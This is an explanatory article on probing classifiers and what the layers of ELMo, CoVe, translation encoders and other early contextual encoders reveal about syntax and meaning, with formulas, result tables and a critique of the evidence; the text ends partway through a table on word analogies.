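# What the layers of ELMo and other early contextual encoders know about language

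## What are contextual word representations, and how does a probe read them?

A contextual word representation is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes for one occurrence of a word, using the sentence around it. The idea became prominent in natural language processing in 2018 with ELMo (short for "embeddings from language models"). Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington trained this network to predict words in news text. Because the training data contained no grammatical labels or dictionary, researchers asked whether the network had still learned about grammar and meaning, and if so, in which layers. To find out, they usually used a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a linguistic label, such as "noun" or "verb", from the network's internal vectors.

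### From one vector per word to one per occurrence

Most language software before ELMo used static word embeddings, which give each word in the vocabulary a single fixed vector. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, introduced the set that later studies usually take as their example. Methods of this kind rest on an old observation from linguistics: words that people use in similar surroundings tend to have related meanings. Smith (2019), in *Contextual Word Representations*, works through a tiny case with three words from a science news story. He counts which words occur within two positions of each, treats the counts as a vector, and compares the vectors by cosine similarity:

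$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Bodies" scores about 0.31 with "objects" and 0 with "astronomers". Real embeddings are based on the same idea but use far more text and far fewer dimensions. A widely used version of GloVe has 300 numbers per word and was trained on 840 billion words of web text.

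Many words have several meanings, but a static embedding gives each word only one vector. Smith points out that WordNet, a dictionary-like database, lists more than thirty senses of "get". Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) illustrated this problem with the word "play" in *Deep contextualized word representations*, the paper that introduced ELMo. The ten words whose GloVe vectors are closest to that of "play" include "playing", "game", "players", "football" and "multiplayer". The list mixes verbs and nouns, mainly reflects the sporting sense of the word, and leaves out the theatrical one.

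ELMo gives "play" a different vector in each sentence. When Peters and colleagues took the vector from a sentence about a baseball player's "spectacular play", the nearest occurrence in a reference corpus came from a sentence praising another player's "excellent play". For a sentence about a Broadway play, the nearest occurrence came from a sentence about actors in a successful stage production. These two chosen examples show what a contextual vector is supposed to do, but they don't measure how reliably ELMo does it.

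### Learning by predicting words

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. In their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue" or "clear" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not. Training needs no human annotation because the text itself supplies the correct next word at every position.

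Some predictions seem to require grammar. *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) discusses the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full." To give "were" a high probability, a model has to retain the information that "flights" is plural, even though the singular "airline" is closer. A simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and updates one vector (its hidden state) at each step, tends to lose such distant information. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector that serves as a memory and is controlled by learned "gates". A gate is a set of numbers near 0 or 1 by which the network multiplies a vector, erasing some entries and keeping others. One gate removes old information from the memory, another adds new information, and a third selects what the network outputs at the current word, which is the word's representation in that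 layer.

A left-to-right model can use only the words before a given position, although the words after it may be just as informative. Peters and colleagues therefore trained a bidirectional language model (biLM), which consists of one model that predicts the next word and one that predicts the previous word. For a sentence of $N$ words $t_1,\dots,t_N$, training makes this sum as large as possible:

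$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p_{\text{fwd}}(t_k\mid t_{<k})\;+\;\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p_{\text{bwd}}(t_k\mid t_{>k})$$

Here $t_{<k}$ means all the words to the left of $t_k$, and $t_{>k}$ all the words to its right. The first sum adds the log probabilities that the forward model gives to the words of the sentence, and the second adds those from the backward model. The two models share the parameters of the input layer and of the output layer, which turns vectors into word probabilities, but each has its own LSTMs.

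At position $k$, the forward model has already read $t_k$ and uses its top vector to predict $t_{k+1}$, while the backward model uses its vector at the same position to predict $t_{k-1}$. The contextual vector for "play" therefore comes from models trained to predict the neighbours of "play", given "play" itself. Neither model combines the two sides of a sentence when it predicts; the researcher joins their vectors end to end afterwards.

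The standard measure of a language model is perplexity:

$$PP=p(t_1,\dots,t_N)^{-1/N}$$

Singh (2023), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, explains perplexity as a weighted average of the number of words that can follow at each point. A perplexity of 40 corresponds roughly to a choice among 40 equally likely words, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per word, so it falls exactly when the training objective rises. ELMo reached 39.7, averaged over its two directions. On the same benchmark, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, had reported 67.6 for a model based on counts of five-word sequences and 51.3 for their best single recurrent model. A larger forward-only network had done better than ELMo, with a perplexity of 30.0. ELMo's designers halved that network's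 dimensions so that their model would take less computation to use.

ELMo was also trained on that benchmark, which contains about 30 million sentences, or some 0.8 billion words, mostly from news. Chelba and colleagues had removed duplicate sentences and shuffled the rest, so ELMo could learn only from context within single sentences. Anything its vectors encode about which noun a pronoun refers to, for example, must come from sentences that contain both.

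### The three layers of ELMo

Layer 0 builds a vector for each word from its letters. It applies 2,048 filters, each of which responds to a short run of characters, and after further processing reduces the result to 512 numbers. It doesn't use the other words in the sentence, so "play" gets the same layer-0 vector in every sentence. In this respect layer 0 is a static embedding like GloVe, but it can also produce a vector for a word that never occurred in training.

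Layer 1 is a pair of LSTMs, one for each direction, that run over the layer-0 vectors. Each outputs 512 numbers per word, and the two outputs are joined into a vector of 1,024. Layer 2 is a second pair of the same size that runs over layer 1's output. A shortcut, called a residual connection, adds layer 1's output to layer 2's. The output layer uses the result to compute the word probabilities.

"Lower" and "higher" refer only to this order of computation, with lower layers nearer the input and higher layers nearer the prediction. Higher layers may also be more abstract, but the terms don't imply it. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that the first layers of a stacked network may supply simple abstractions from which later layers build larger ones, much as early stages of human vision detect edges that later stages assemble into shapes. Whether ELMo works this way has to be tested.

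To use ELMo in another system, researchers need one vector per word, and they have three. Earlier work had simply taken the top layer. Peters and colleagues instead used a weighted average of all the layers, now often called a scalar mix:

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k^{task}=\gamma^{task}\sum_{j=0}^{L}s_j^{task}\,\mathbf{h}_{k,j}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{k,j}$ is the vector of word $k$ at layer $j$, and $L$ is the number of LSTM layers, which is 2 for ELMo. The weights $s_j$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ scales the whole vector. The system for the new task learns its own $s_j$ and $\gamma$ during training, while the biLM's parameters stay fixed. A large $s_1$ suggests that the task draws mainly on layer 1. But the weights are a rough guide at best, because they may partly offset differences in the typical size of the numbers in each layer, and because researchers sometimes add a penalty during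 training that pushes the weights towards equality.

ELMo is an encoder, a trained network that turns a sentence into contextual representations. Encoders can also be trained on tasks other than language modelling. The slightly older CoVe, for example, takes its vectors from the encoder of an English-German translation system. Encoders can also use networks other than LSTMs. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) built biLMs from three kinds of network, which differ in how one word can influence the vector of another. An LSTM must compress everything it has processed so far into its running state. In a convolutional network, each position draws on a small window of neighbours, so distant words affect each other only through a stack of layers (sixteen in their version). In a self-attention network, or transformer, each position draws directly on other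 positions, however far away.

### What a probe predicts

Linguists describe sentences at several levels, and each level supplies labels for a probe.

| Level | What the label records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | How the form of a word is built | "birds" is "bird" with a plural ending |
| Part of speech (POS) | The class of a word in its sentence | In "Janet will back the bill", "back" is a verb |
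| Constituents | The kind of phrase that a run of words forms | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase |
| Dependencies | The link between a word and the word it depends on | In "Atmosphere is always fun", "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun" |
| Semantic roles | The part a phrase plays in an event | In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the doer and John the one affected |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Obama" and "the former president" may be one person |
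| Word sense | Which dictionary meaning a word has | "play" as a stage work or as a move in a game |

POS tags, constituents, dependencies and CCG supertags belong to syntax. A CCG supertag is like a much more detailed POS tag that also specifies how a word combines with its neighbours. The supertag of "pushed", for example, shows that it takes a subject on its left and an object on its right. Semantic roles, coreference and word sense concern meaning, although syntax and meaning are not sharply separated. The subject of a sentence is usually the doer, although not in a passive sentence such as "John was pushed by Mary".

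The levels also differ in how much of the sentence they involve. A word's spelling is often enough to determine its morphology, and the word and its immediate neighbours mostly determine its part of speech, whereas a pronoun and the noun it refers to can be at opposite ends of a sentence. A layer may therefore do well on coreference because it captures meaning, or only because it captures relations between distant words.

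### A probe at work

Belinkov (2021) describes the general procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. A model $f$ first learns a task from one dataset, and its layer $l$ represents an input $x$ as $f_l(x)$. The probe is a second model, $g$, which learns to predict a linguistic property $z$ from $f_l(x)$, using a different dataset labeled with $z$. Belinkov traces the approach to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on static embeddings. It was appealing because the vectors are opaque. No single one of the 1,024 numbers means "verb", and a good score on a practical application does not show which information in the vector was responsible.

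The POS test that Peters and colleagues ran on ELMo is about as simple as probing gets. The encoder is frozen, so that nothing in the test can change its parameters. The researcher feeds it sentences from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which human annotators have marked the part of speech of every word, and stores the layer-1 vector of each word. A linear classifier then computes a score for each possible tag $z$:

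$$\text{score}_z=\mathbf{w}_z\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_z$$

Each tag's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the word's vector $\mathbf{h}$, plus a constant, and the probe predicts the tag with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights $\mathbf{w}_z$ and the constants $b_z$ to make the predictions fit the annotators' tags as well as possible.

In "Janet will back the bill", the classifier gets only the vector for "back", not those for the words around it. If it correctly labels "back" a verb here and a noun in "her back hurts", the vectors must already encode the difference, since the word is the same. The probe is kept simple because a linear classifier, as Peters and colleagues note, adds little capacity of its own and so comes close to testing the representation directly.

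The researchers then tested the classifier on sentences that were not in its training data. Accuracy, the share of words tagged correctly, was 97.3% with the layer-1 vectors. A new classifier trained on the layer-2 vectors of the same words reached 96.8%. Because both accuracies are close to 100%, it is better to compare error rates. The layer-2 classifier made 3.2 errors per hundred words, nearly a fifth more than the 2.7 made with layer 1.

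Accuracy works well when every item has exactly one label and no label swamps the rest. It misleads for a task such as coreference, where most pairs of expressions do not refer to the same thing and a classifier that always answers "no" would be right most of the time. For such tasks researchers report F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the true cases that it finds:

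$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a text contains 16 coreferent pairs and a classifier marks 10 pairs, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is about 0.62, usually written as 62. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) used F1 for every task in *What Do You Learn from Context*, from POS tags to coreference, to have one scale throughout.

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) reason that if a simple model can predict a property of a word from its vector alone, it is reasonable to conclude that the vector encodes the property. Researchers also compared scores between layers. If the type of classifier, the sentences and the labels stay the same, the layer with the better score should be the one from which the property is easier to extract. Peters and colleagues therefore took the POS result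 as a sign that ELMo's lower LSTM layer represents syntax better than its upper one. The encoder had been trained only to predict words, so good scores across many levels would mean that prediction alone teaches a network a good deal of linguistic structure, unless the probe had learned the labels by itself or had found information that the encoder never uses. In their second paper of 2018, Peters and colleagues concluded that biLMs learn much more about the structure of language than researchers had previously appreciated.

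## What did the first layer-by-layer tests find?

Researchers first compared layers in machine translation systems, before ELMo existed. A neural translation system has an encoder and a decoder, which produces the translation from the encoder's vectors. The system learns from pairs of sentences with no grammatical labels, so, as with ELMo, researchers can ask whether its encoder learns grammar anyway.

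### Translation encoders

In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) trained one system to translate English into French and another to translate it into German, each on about four million sentence pairs. Both encoders had two LSTM layers of 1,000 units. They froze the encoders and trained linear classifiers to predict five labels from the LSTM's memory vector. Two labels describe a single word: its part of speech and the type of the smallest phrase that contains it. The other three describe a whole sentence: whether it is active or passive, whether it is in the past tense, and which phrases are at the top of its syntax tree, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The classifiers predicted word labels from the vector just after the encoder had read the word, and sentence labels from the vector after the last word.

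Accuracy was higher with the lower layer for both word labels and with the upper layer for the sentence labels, most clearly for tense. Shi and colleagues concluded that the lower layer preserves local features, while more global and abstract information tends to be stored in the upper layer. All five labels are broadly syntactic, so the contrast at this stage was between local and global information, not between syntax and meaning.

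"Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?" also tested whether an encoder trained on a different task would capture voice as well as the English-French translation encoder did. It used the same kind of network, trained as an autoencoder to reproduce its input sentence. On 1,000 test sentences, the classifier distinguished active from passive with 92.8% accuracy using the translation encoder's vectors and 82.7% using the autoencoder's. Always answering "active" scores 82.8%. A network can evidently learn to copy sentences well without storing their voice in a form that a linear classifier can find.

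In a second experiment, they kept the encoders frozen and trained a new decoder to write out the full parse tree of each sentence. The trees from the two translation encoders reached an F1 of about 80, compared with 59 for the autoencoder. These scores probably overstate how well all the encoders did, because they cover only the trees with the right number of words, which were fewer than half of the 2,416 in the test.

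Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, turned to languages whose words change form more than English words do. They trained two-layer LSTM systems on translated TED talks and probed the encoders for POS and for full morphological tags, which also record properties such as case, gender and number. Their probe had one hidden layer, so it could combine the numbers in a vector in more complicated ways than a linear classifier can. A linear probe showed similar trends at lower scores. These are their accuracies for encoders that translate into English:

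| Source language and label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, POS | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| French, POS | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Czech, POS | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| German, morphology | 87.6 | 89.5 | 88.7 |

Layer 1 scores highest in every row, although its lead over layer 2 ranges from 0.1 to 1.3 points. German and French encoders that built their word vectors from letters, as ELMo's layer 0 does, showed the same order at higher scores. Automatic taggers rather than human annotators produced the labels in this comparison, so differences as small as 0.1 points may be unreliable.

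The second layer improved the translations. For Arabic to Hebrew, it added 1.1 points of BLEU, a score that measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. Since the second layer was worse for word structure, it must contribute something else to translation. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that this was word meaning, but none of their probes tested meaning.

A second study, *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018), compared POS tags with 66 semantic tags, which label what each word contributes to the meaning of its sentence. In "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", the word "herself" has the same POS tag but different semantic tags, because the first "herself" refers back to Sarah and the second only adds emphasis. A translator into Spanish has to make this distinction, since Spanish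 uses different words for the two.

The encoders in this study had four LSTM layers and learned from two million sentences of United Nations documents. The researchers trained separate systems from English into Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. Some encoders read only from left to right, and others read in both directions. The averages over the five target languages were:

| Encoder and label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
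|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, POS | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Left to right, semantic | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Both directions, POS | 87.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Both directions, semantic | 81.9 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

Accuracy improved by far the most from layer 0 to layer 1, where the encoder first takes the rest of the sentence into account. Above layer 1 it hardly changed. In the bidirectional encoders, POS accuracy fell by 0.5 points between layers 1 and 4, while semantic accuracy rose by 0.6. In the left-to-right encoders, the changes were 0.1 and 0.4 points. These figures are averages, and individual systems varied. POS accuracy was highest at layer 1 when the target language was Arabic, Russian or Chinese, but at layer 4 when it was Spanish or French. The researchers thought this might be because Spanish and French are closer to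 English. Semantic accuracy was higher at layer 4 than at layer 1 for every target language except Chinese, where they tied.

The POS scores look less impressive beside a simple baseline that gives each word its most common tag in the training data, regardless of the sentence. This baseline reaches 91.95% on POS, about the same as every upper layer of the left-to-right encoders. On semantic tags it reaches only 82.0%, well below those layers. Word identity and grammatical category are closely correlated, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out, so a probe may get the category right from the word's identity alone.

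The semantic tags that gained most from the upper layers were those for discourse relations, such as whether a conjunction joins two clauses or only two words. One test sentence reports that a battle broke out after gunmen fired on troops. From layer 1, the probe tagged "after" as a preposition, and from layer 4 it correctly tagged it as introducing a clause. This distinction depends as much on the sentence's structure as on its meaning, and making it requires information from a fairly long stretch of text. Words for necessity, possibility and negation, such as "must" and "not", did better at layer 1. They are surely semantic too, but they are few and mostly unambiguous, so a probe can simply memorise them. Shi and colleagues had proposed a division into local and global information, which fits both cases at least as well as a division into syntax and meaning.

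Belinkov's group also trained autoencoders in both studies, with the same outcome as in 2016. The English autoencoder in the second study copied its input almost perfectly, but POS accuracy from its layer 4 vectors was only 86.9%, below the 87.4% from layer 0. Processing a lot of text is therefore not enough for an LSTM to acquire the grammatical information found in the translation encoders.

### Simple tasks at lower layers

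Another reason to expect an order among the layers came from training networks on labels instead of probing them. In *Deep multi-task learning with low level tasks supervised at lower layers*, Søgaard and Goldberg (2016) trained a three-layer bidirectional LSTM jointly on POS tagging and a harder syntactic task, either CCG supertagging or chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases. The classifier for the harder task always used layer 3, while the POS classifier used layer 3 in one version and layer 1 in another. In the second version, POS tagging errors didn't change any weights above layer 1, so only the harder task trained the two upper layers.

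| Where the network learned POS | Chunking (F1) | CCG supertagging (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95.28 | 91.04 |
| Layer 3 | 95.30 | 92.94 |
| Layer 1 | 95.56 | 93.26 |

For supertagging, most of the gain came from training on POS at all, and moving that training down to layer 1 added another 0.32 points. For chunking, POS training at layer 3 had almost no effect, and nearly all the gain came from putting it at layer 1. Søgaard and Goldberg suggest that the results of some tasks are useful for others. Knowing that a word is a verb helps in choosing its supertag, so the network benefits if its lower layers have already identified the part of speech.

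The same method did not improve name recognition or the tagging of words with broad classes of meaning. The researchers suspected that it works only when the tasks are sufficiently alike, for instance all syntactic. Their result makes it plausible that a network would arrive at such an order by itself, but because they imposed the order, a probe is needed to show whether one does.

### Four levels of syntax in four networks

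The translation studies had mostly compared different kinds of labels. In *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) designed a more systematic test, using labels from successively higher levels of the parse tree. For each word, a probe predicts its part of speech and the types of the first, second and third constituents above it, which the paper calls the parent, grandparent and great-grandparent.

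Take the word "sofa" in "The dog slept on the sofa." It is a noun. The smallest phrase around it is the noun phrase "the sofa", which lies inside the prepositional phrase "on the sofa", which in turn lies inside the verb phrase "slept on the sofa". If the same words come in a different order, only the top of the ladder changes:

| Sentence | POS | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
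| The dog slept on the sofa. | noun | noun phrase | prepositional phrase | verb phrase |
| The dog on the sofa slept. | noun | noun phrase | prepositional phrase | noun phrase |

In the second sentence, "on the sofa" belongs to the larger noun phrase "the dog on the sofa". The probe's only input is the vector for "sofa", so that vector has to encode the difference. The word alone is a weaker predictor of the label at higher levels. A baseline that always gives a word its most common label scores 88.0% on POS, 81.9% on the parent, 54.2% on the grandparent and 45.1% on the great-grandparent.

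Blevins and colleagues ran this test on four LSTM networks, each trained on a different task: dependency parsing, semantic role labelling, English-German translation and language modelling. They describe each network as having four layers above the input, after joining pairs of layers in the role-labelling network. The language model was bidirectional in the same way as ELMo but had twice as many LSTM layers. The table gives the best layer for each level, with its accuracy in brackets.

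| Training objective | POS | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | 0 (99.9) | 3 (93.8) | 4 (82.5) | 4 (71.8) |
| Semantic role labelling | 1 (90.6) | 2 (88.9) | 3 (75.5) | 3 (64.5) |
| Translation | 1 (92.7) | 3 (90.9) | 4 (77.8) | 4 (67.5) |
| Language modelling | 2 (93.6) | 2 (92.3) | 2 (78.6) | 2 (64.2) |

In the first three networks, labels higher in the tree are predicted best from higher layers. The parser's 99.9% accuracy on POS means little because POS tags are part of its input, but its constituent labels still follow this order. The differences between layers can be large. In the translation network, accuracy on the great-grandparent label rises from 56.3% at layer 1 to 67.5% at layer 4, while POS accuracy falls from 92.7% to 92.0%.

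The language model fits this pattern less well. Layer 2 is its best layer for all four levels, although Blevins and colleagues report a correspondence between depth in the network and depth in the tree "in every case". It does show a weaker form of the order, since the second layer helps much more with higher-level syntax. Between layers 1 and 2 the language model gains 2.7 points on POS, 5.1 on the parent, 16.1 on the grandparent and 17.2 on the great-grandparent. At layer 1 it already does well on POS but is only two points above the baseline on the great-grandparent. The language model is also the network most like ELMo, so this exception makes it harder to support a general claim about ELMo.

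After layer 2, the language model gets worse on all four levels. The researchers suggest that its upper layers replace syntactic information with information about word probabilities, which the network has to output. The role-labelling network declines more drastically. By its last layer, POS accuracy has dropped to 53.9%, far below what the word alone would give.

The four networks also learned from different data. The parser used a treebank of English web text, the translation system used a standard set of English-German sentence pairs, and the other two used the CoNLL-2012 corpus, which also supplied the probe's sentences. Their vectors differ in size too. The scores therefore can't rank the four objectives, because a fair ranking would need networks that differ only in their objective. Comparisons between the layers of one network don't have this problem.

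In another test, the probe received the vectors of two words and had to predict whether they had a direct dependency link. Half of the pairs were linked, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy for the language model rose from 62% at layer 0 to 80% at layer 3, then fell to 73% at layer 4. The translation network peaked at 73% at layer 1 and scored 63% at the layers above. In the constituent test, the same network had kept improving up to layer 4 on the two highest levels, so even within syntax the best layer depends on what the probe has to predict.

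In *Encodings of Source Syntax*, Chang and Rafferty (2020) later tested the top layer of translation encoders with five foreign target languages on the four constituent tasks. All the encoders beat the word-only baseline on parent, grandparent and great-grandparent, but fell slightly short of it on POS. This fits the idea that the top layer is better suited to larger structures, but in the earlier tests the top layer of the translation network had beaten the POS baseline by four points. One likely reason for the difference is that Chang and Rafferty's encoders read only from left to right, which was also associated with lower POS scores in the United Nations experiments.

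### ELMo's two tests

Peters and colleagues tested ELMo itself in their first paper of 2018, with one task for syntax and one for meaning. The syntactic task was the POS test in which layer 1 scored 97.3% and layer 2 scored 96.8%. Both scores were high for the time. Three networks dedicated to tagging had scored between 97.3% and 97.8%. CoVe, which also has two LSTM layers, scored four points lower than ELMo at each layer.

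For meaning they chose word sense disambiguation, in which a system has to pick the right dictionary sense for each word. Their method, which resembles one that Melamud, Goldberger and Dagan had used with their own network in *context2vec* (2016), needs no classifier at all. The researchers ran ELMo over SemCor, a corpus in which annotators have marked words with their senses from WordNet. For each sense $s$ they averaged the vectors of all its occurrences:

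$$\mathbf{c}_s=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\mathbf{h}_i^{(s)}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of times the sense occurs in SemCor, and $\mathbf{h}_i^{(s)}$ is the vector of its $i$-th occurrence, from the layer being tested. For "play", one average might represent the stage work and another the move in a game. When "play" appears in a test sentence, the method computes its vector in that context and chooses the sense whose average is closest.

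If a word never occurs in SemCor, the method has nothing to compare and falls back on the first sense that WordNet lists. This is a good guess, because WordNet tends to put common senses first. Choosing the first sense for every word gives an F1 of 65.9 on the four test sets that the researchers used. (As every word gets an answer, F1 here is the same as accuracy.)

| Vectors | POS accuracy | WSD F1 |
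|---|---|---|
| CoVe, layer 1 | 93.3 | 59.4 |
| CoVe, layer 2 | 92.8 | 64.7 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 67.4 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.8 | 69.0 |
| Always the first sense | – | 65.9 |

ELMo's second layer came close to two specialised word sense disambiguation (WSD) systems, which had scored 69.9 and 70.1. CoVe's layers ranked in the same order as ELMo's, with a wider gap between them on WSD. Its layer 2 separated senses better than layer 1, but even layer 2 did worse than always picking a word's first sense, so neither layer is useful for WSD with this method.

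Peters and colleagues concluded from these scores that the lower layers represent syntax better and the higher layers represent meaning better. They also used the scores to explain why a mixture of all layers works best in applications.

### How large was the difference?

The claim about ELMo rested on layer 1 beating layer 2 by 0.5 points on POS tagging and layer 2 beating layer 1 by 1.6 points on WSD. Peters and colleagues gave no error bars for either result, but the POS gap is unlikely to be an accident of the test sentences. The second study by Belinkov and colleagues used a standard test set of about 54,000 words from the same newspaper corpus. On a set that size, half a point is about 270 words, several times the usual sampling error. The POS gap is also larger as a share of errors. Layer 1 made about one-sixth fewer errors than layer 2 on POS, while layer 2 made only about one-twentieth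 fewer than layer 1 on WSD.

Layer 1 beats the first-sense baseline by 1.5 points and layer 2 beats it by 3.1, so the WSD gap looks more substantial when measured against that baseline. The fallback also makes the layers look more alike than they are, because both give the same answer when a word is missing from SemCor. They also give the same answer when SemCor contains only one of the word's senses. On words where the answer depends on the vectors, the difference must be larger than 1.6 points, but how much larger depends on how many such words there were.

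The two tests also use the vectors differently. A linear classifier can learn to ignore numbers that are unrelated to part of speech, but the nearest-neighbour method used for word senses cannot, because every number in the vector affects the distance. Layer 1 might therefore contain as much information about word senses as layer 2 and still score lower, if its vectors also vary a great deal for other reasons. The WSD result shows only that senses are easier to tell apart by distance in layer 2, not that layer 2 contains more information about meaning.

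The claim has some support, because the direction was the same in ELMo, in CoVe and, on average, in the United Nations encoders, despite their different training. But the choice of tasks weakens it. POS is the simplest and most local kind of syntax, and Blevins and colleagues had shown that larger constituents can be easier to read from higher layers, in some networks from the very top one. All the encoders were also LSTMs, so nobody yet knew whether other types of network would show the same order. And with only two contextual layers, ELMo could not show whether its second layer was better at meaning or just better at using distant words. Clues to a word's sense, unlike clues to its part of speech, may be anywhere in the sentence, so either explanation would produce the scores that Peters and colleagues found.

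## Does the order of layers depend on the type of network?

In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, their second paper of 2018, Peters and colleagues tested whether the order of the layers is specific to LSTMs. They trained biLMs built from three types of network on the same text and compared what each layer encodes.

### Three ways to carry context

An LSTM passes context along the sentence from word to word. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, give the formula by which it updates its memory, here called $\mathbf{m}$, at word $t$:

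$$\mathbf{m}_t=\mathbf{u}_t\odot\mathbf{n}_t+\mathbf{r}_t\odot\mathbf{m}_{t-1}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The gate $\mathbf{r}$ erases part of the old memory, and the gate $\mathbf{u}$ selects what to add from the new content $\mathbf{n}$, which depends on the current word and the previous output. Information from ten words back has to survive ten of these updates. This can happen in any layer, so even layer 1 can depend on the whole sentence up to that point.

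A gated convolutional network has no running memory. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the kind that Peters and colleagues adapted. Each layer combines the vectors in a fixed window, which in this case is four words wide:

$$\mathbf{h}_t=\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{3}\mathbf{W}_j\mathbf{x}_{t-j}+\mathbf{b}\Big)\odot\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{3}\mathbf{V}_j\mathbf{x}_{t-j}+\mathbf{d}\Big)$$

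Here $\mathbf{x}$ stands for the vectors from the layer below. The left bracket mixes the vector of word $t$ with those of the three words before it. The function $\sigma$ turns the right bracket into numbers between 0 and 1, which act as a gate. Each further layer extends the reach by three words, so at layer $L$ the forward model's vector depends on $3L+1$ words: 4 at layer 1, 10 at layer 3 and 49 at layer 16. The backward model does the same with the words that follow. Sentences in the training corpus average about 20 words. Dauphin and colleagues compare this growth to a syntax tree, where small phrases combine into larger ones.

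The self-attention network, or transformer, comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. From each word's vector, a layer computes a "query" $\mathbf{q}$, a "key" $\mathbf{k}$ and a "value" $\mathbf{v}$. In the forward model, the output for word $t$ is a weighted average of the values of all words up to $t$:

$$\mathbf{a}_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\mathbf{v}_j,\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

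The weight $\alpha_{tj}$ is large when the key of word $j$ matches the query of word $t$, and $d$ is the dimension of these vectors. Each layer does this eight times in parallel with different learned queries, keys and values, then transforms the result at each position separately. Because an average ignores word order, the network also adds a code for each word's position to the input. Attention connects a word to one thirty positions back in a single step, as it does to a neighbour. Vaswani and colleagues argue that these short paths make relations between distant words easier to learn.

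These mechanisms give different reasons to expect an order among the layers. In the convolutional network, some order is unavoidable because layer 1 cannot relate a pronoun to a noun ten words earlier. The LSTM and the transformer have no such limit. But the transformer's first layer computes its attention weights from vectors that contain no context, so anything that depends on another word's role in the sentence probably requires a higher layer. The order did not appear only in the convolutional network, so limited reach is not enough to explain it.

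### Four networks and one corpus

Peters and colleagues used the original two-layer ELMo and trained three new biLMs on the same corpus of shuffled news sentences. Like ELMo, the new networks have residual connections between layers, and their contextual vectors are the same size as ELMo's. The parameter counts and times in the table are for the contextual layers only.

| Network | Layers | Perplexity | Parameters (millions) | Time for a 20-word sentence (ms) |
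|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (ELMo) | 2 | 39.7 | 76 | 44 |
| LSTM | 4 | 37.5 | 151 | 85 |
| Transformer | 6 | 40.7 | 38 | 12 |
| Convolutional | 16 | 44.5 | 67 | 9 |

The aim was to compare networks that predict words about equally well. The convolutional network is the weakest of the four, but convolutional networks are not weaker in general. On the same corpus, Dauphin and colleagues had reached a perplexity of 38.1 with a convolutional network trained on a single graphics processor, against 39.8 for a comparable LSTM.

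The researchers replaced GloVe with each biLM's scalar mix in systems for four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, labelling semantic roles, parsing, and recognising names. All four biLMs beat GloVe on every task, and an LSTM scored highest on each. The differences between the biLMs were mostly smaller than their lead over GloVe. In parsing, for example, GloVe reached an F1 of 91.8, the convolutional network 92.9, the transformer 93.7 and both LSTMs 93.9.

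### Does layer 0 encode only spelling?

Layer 0 computes a word's vector from its letters alone. Peters and colleagues tested what this vector contains with word analogies such as "bird is to birds as goat is to ...". The usual method subtracts the vector of "bird" from that of "birds", adds the vector of "goat", and checks whether the nearest word is "goats". Analogies like this one are classed as syntactic, while the semantic ones include "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to ...", where the answer is "Norway".

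As a control, the researchers built vectors from spelling alone. They used a fixed formula to assign every run of one, two or three letters in a word to one of 300 positions in the vector. The table gives the percentage of analogies solved with each set of vectors.

| Vectors | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 77.9 | 79.2 |
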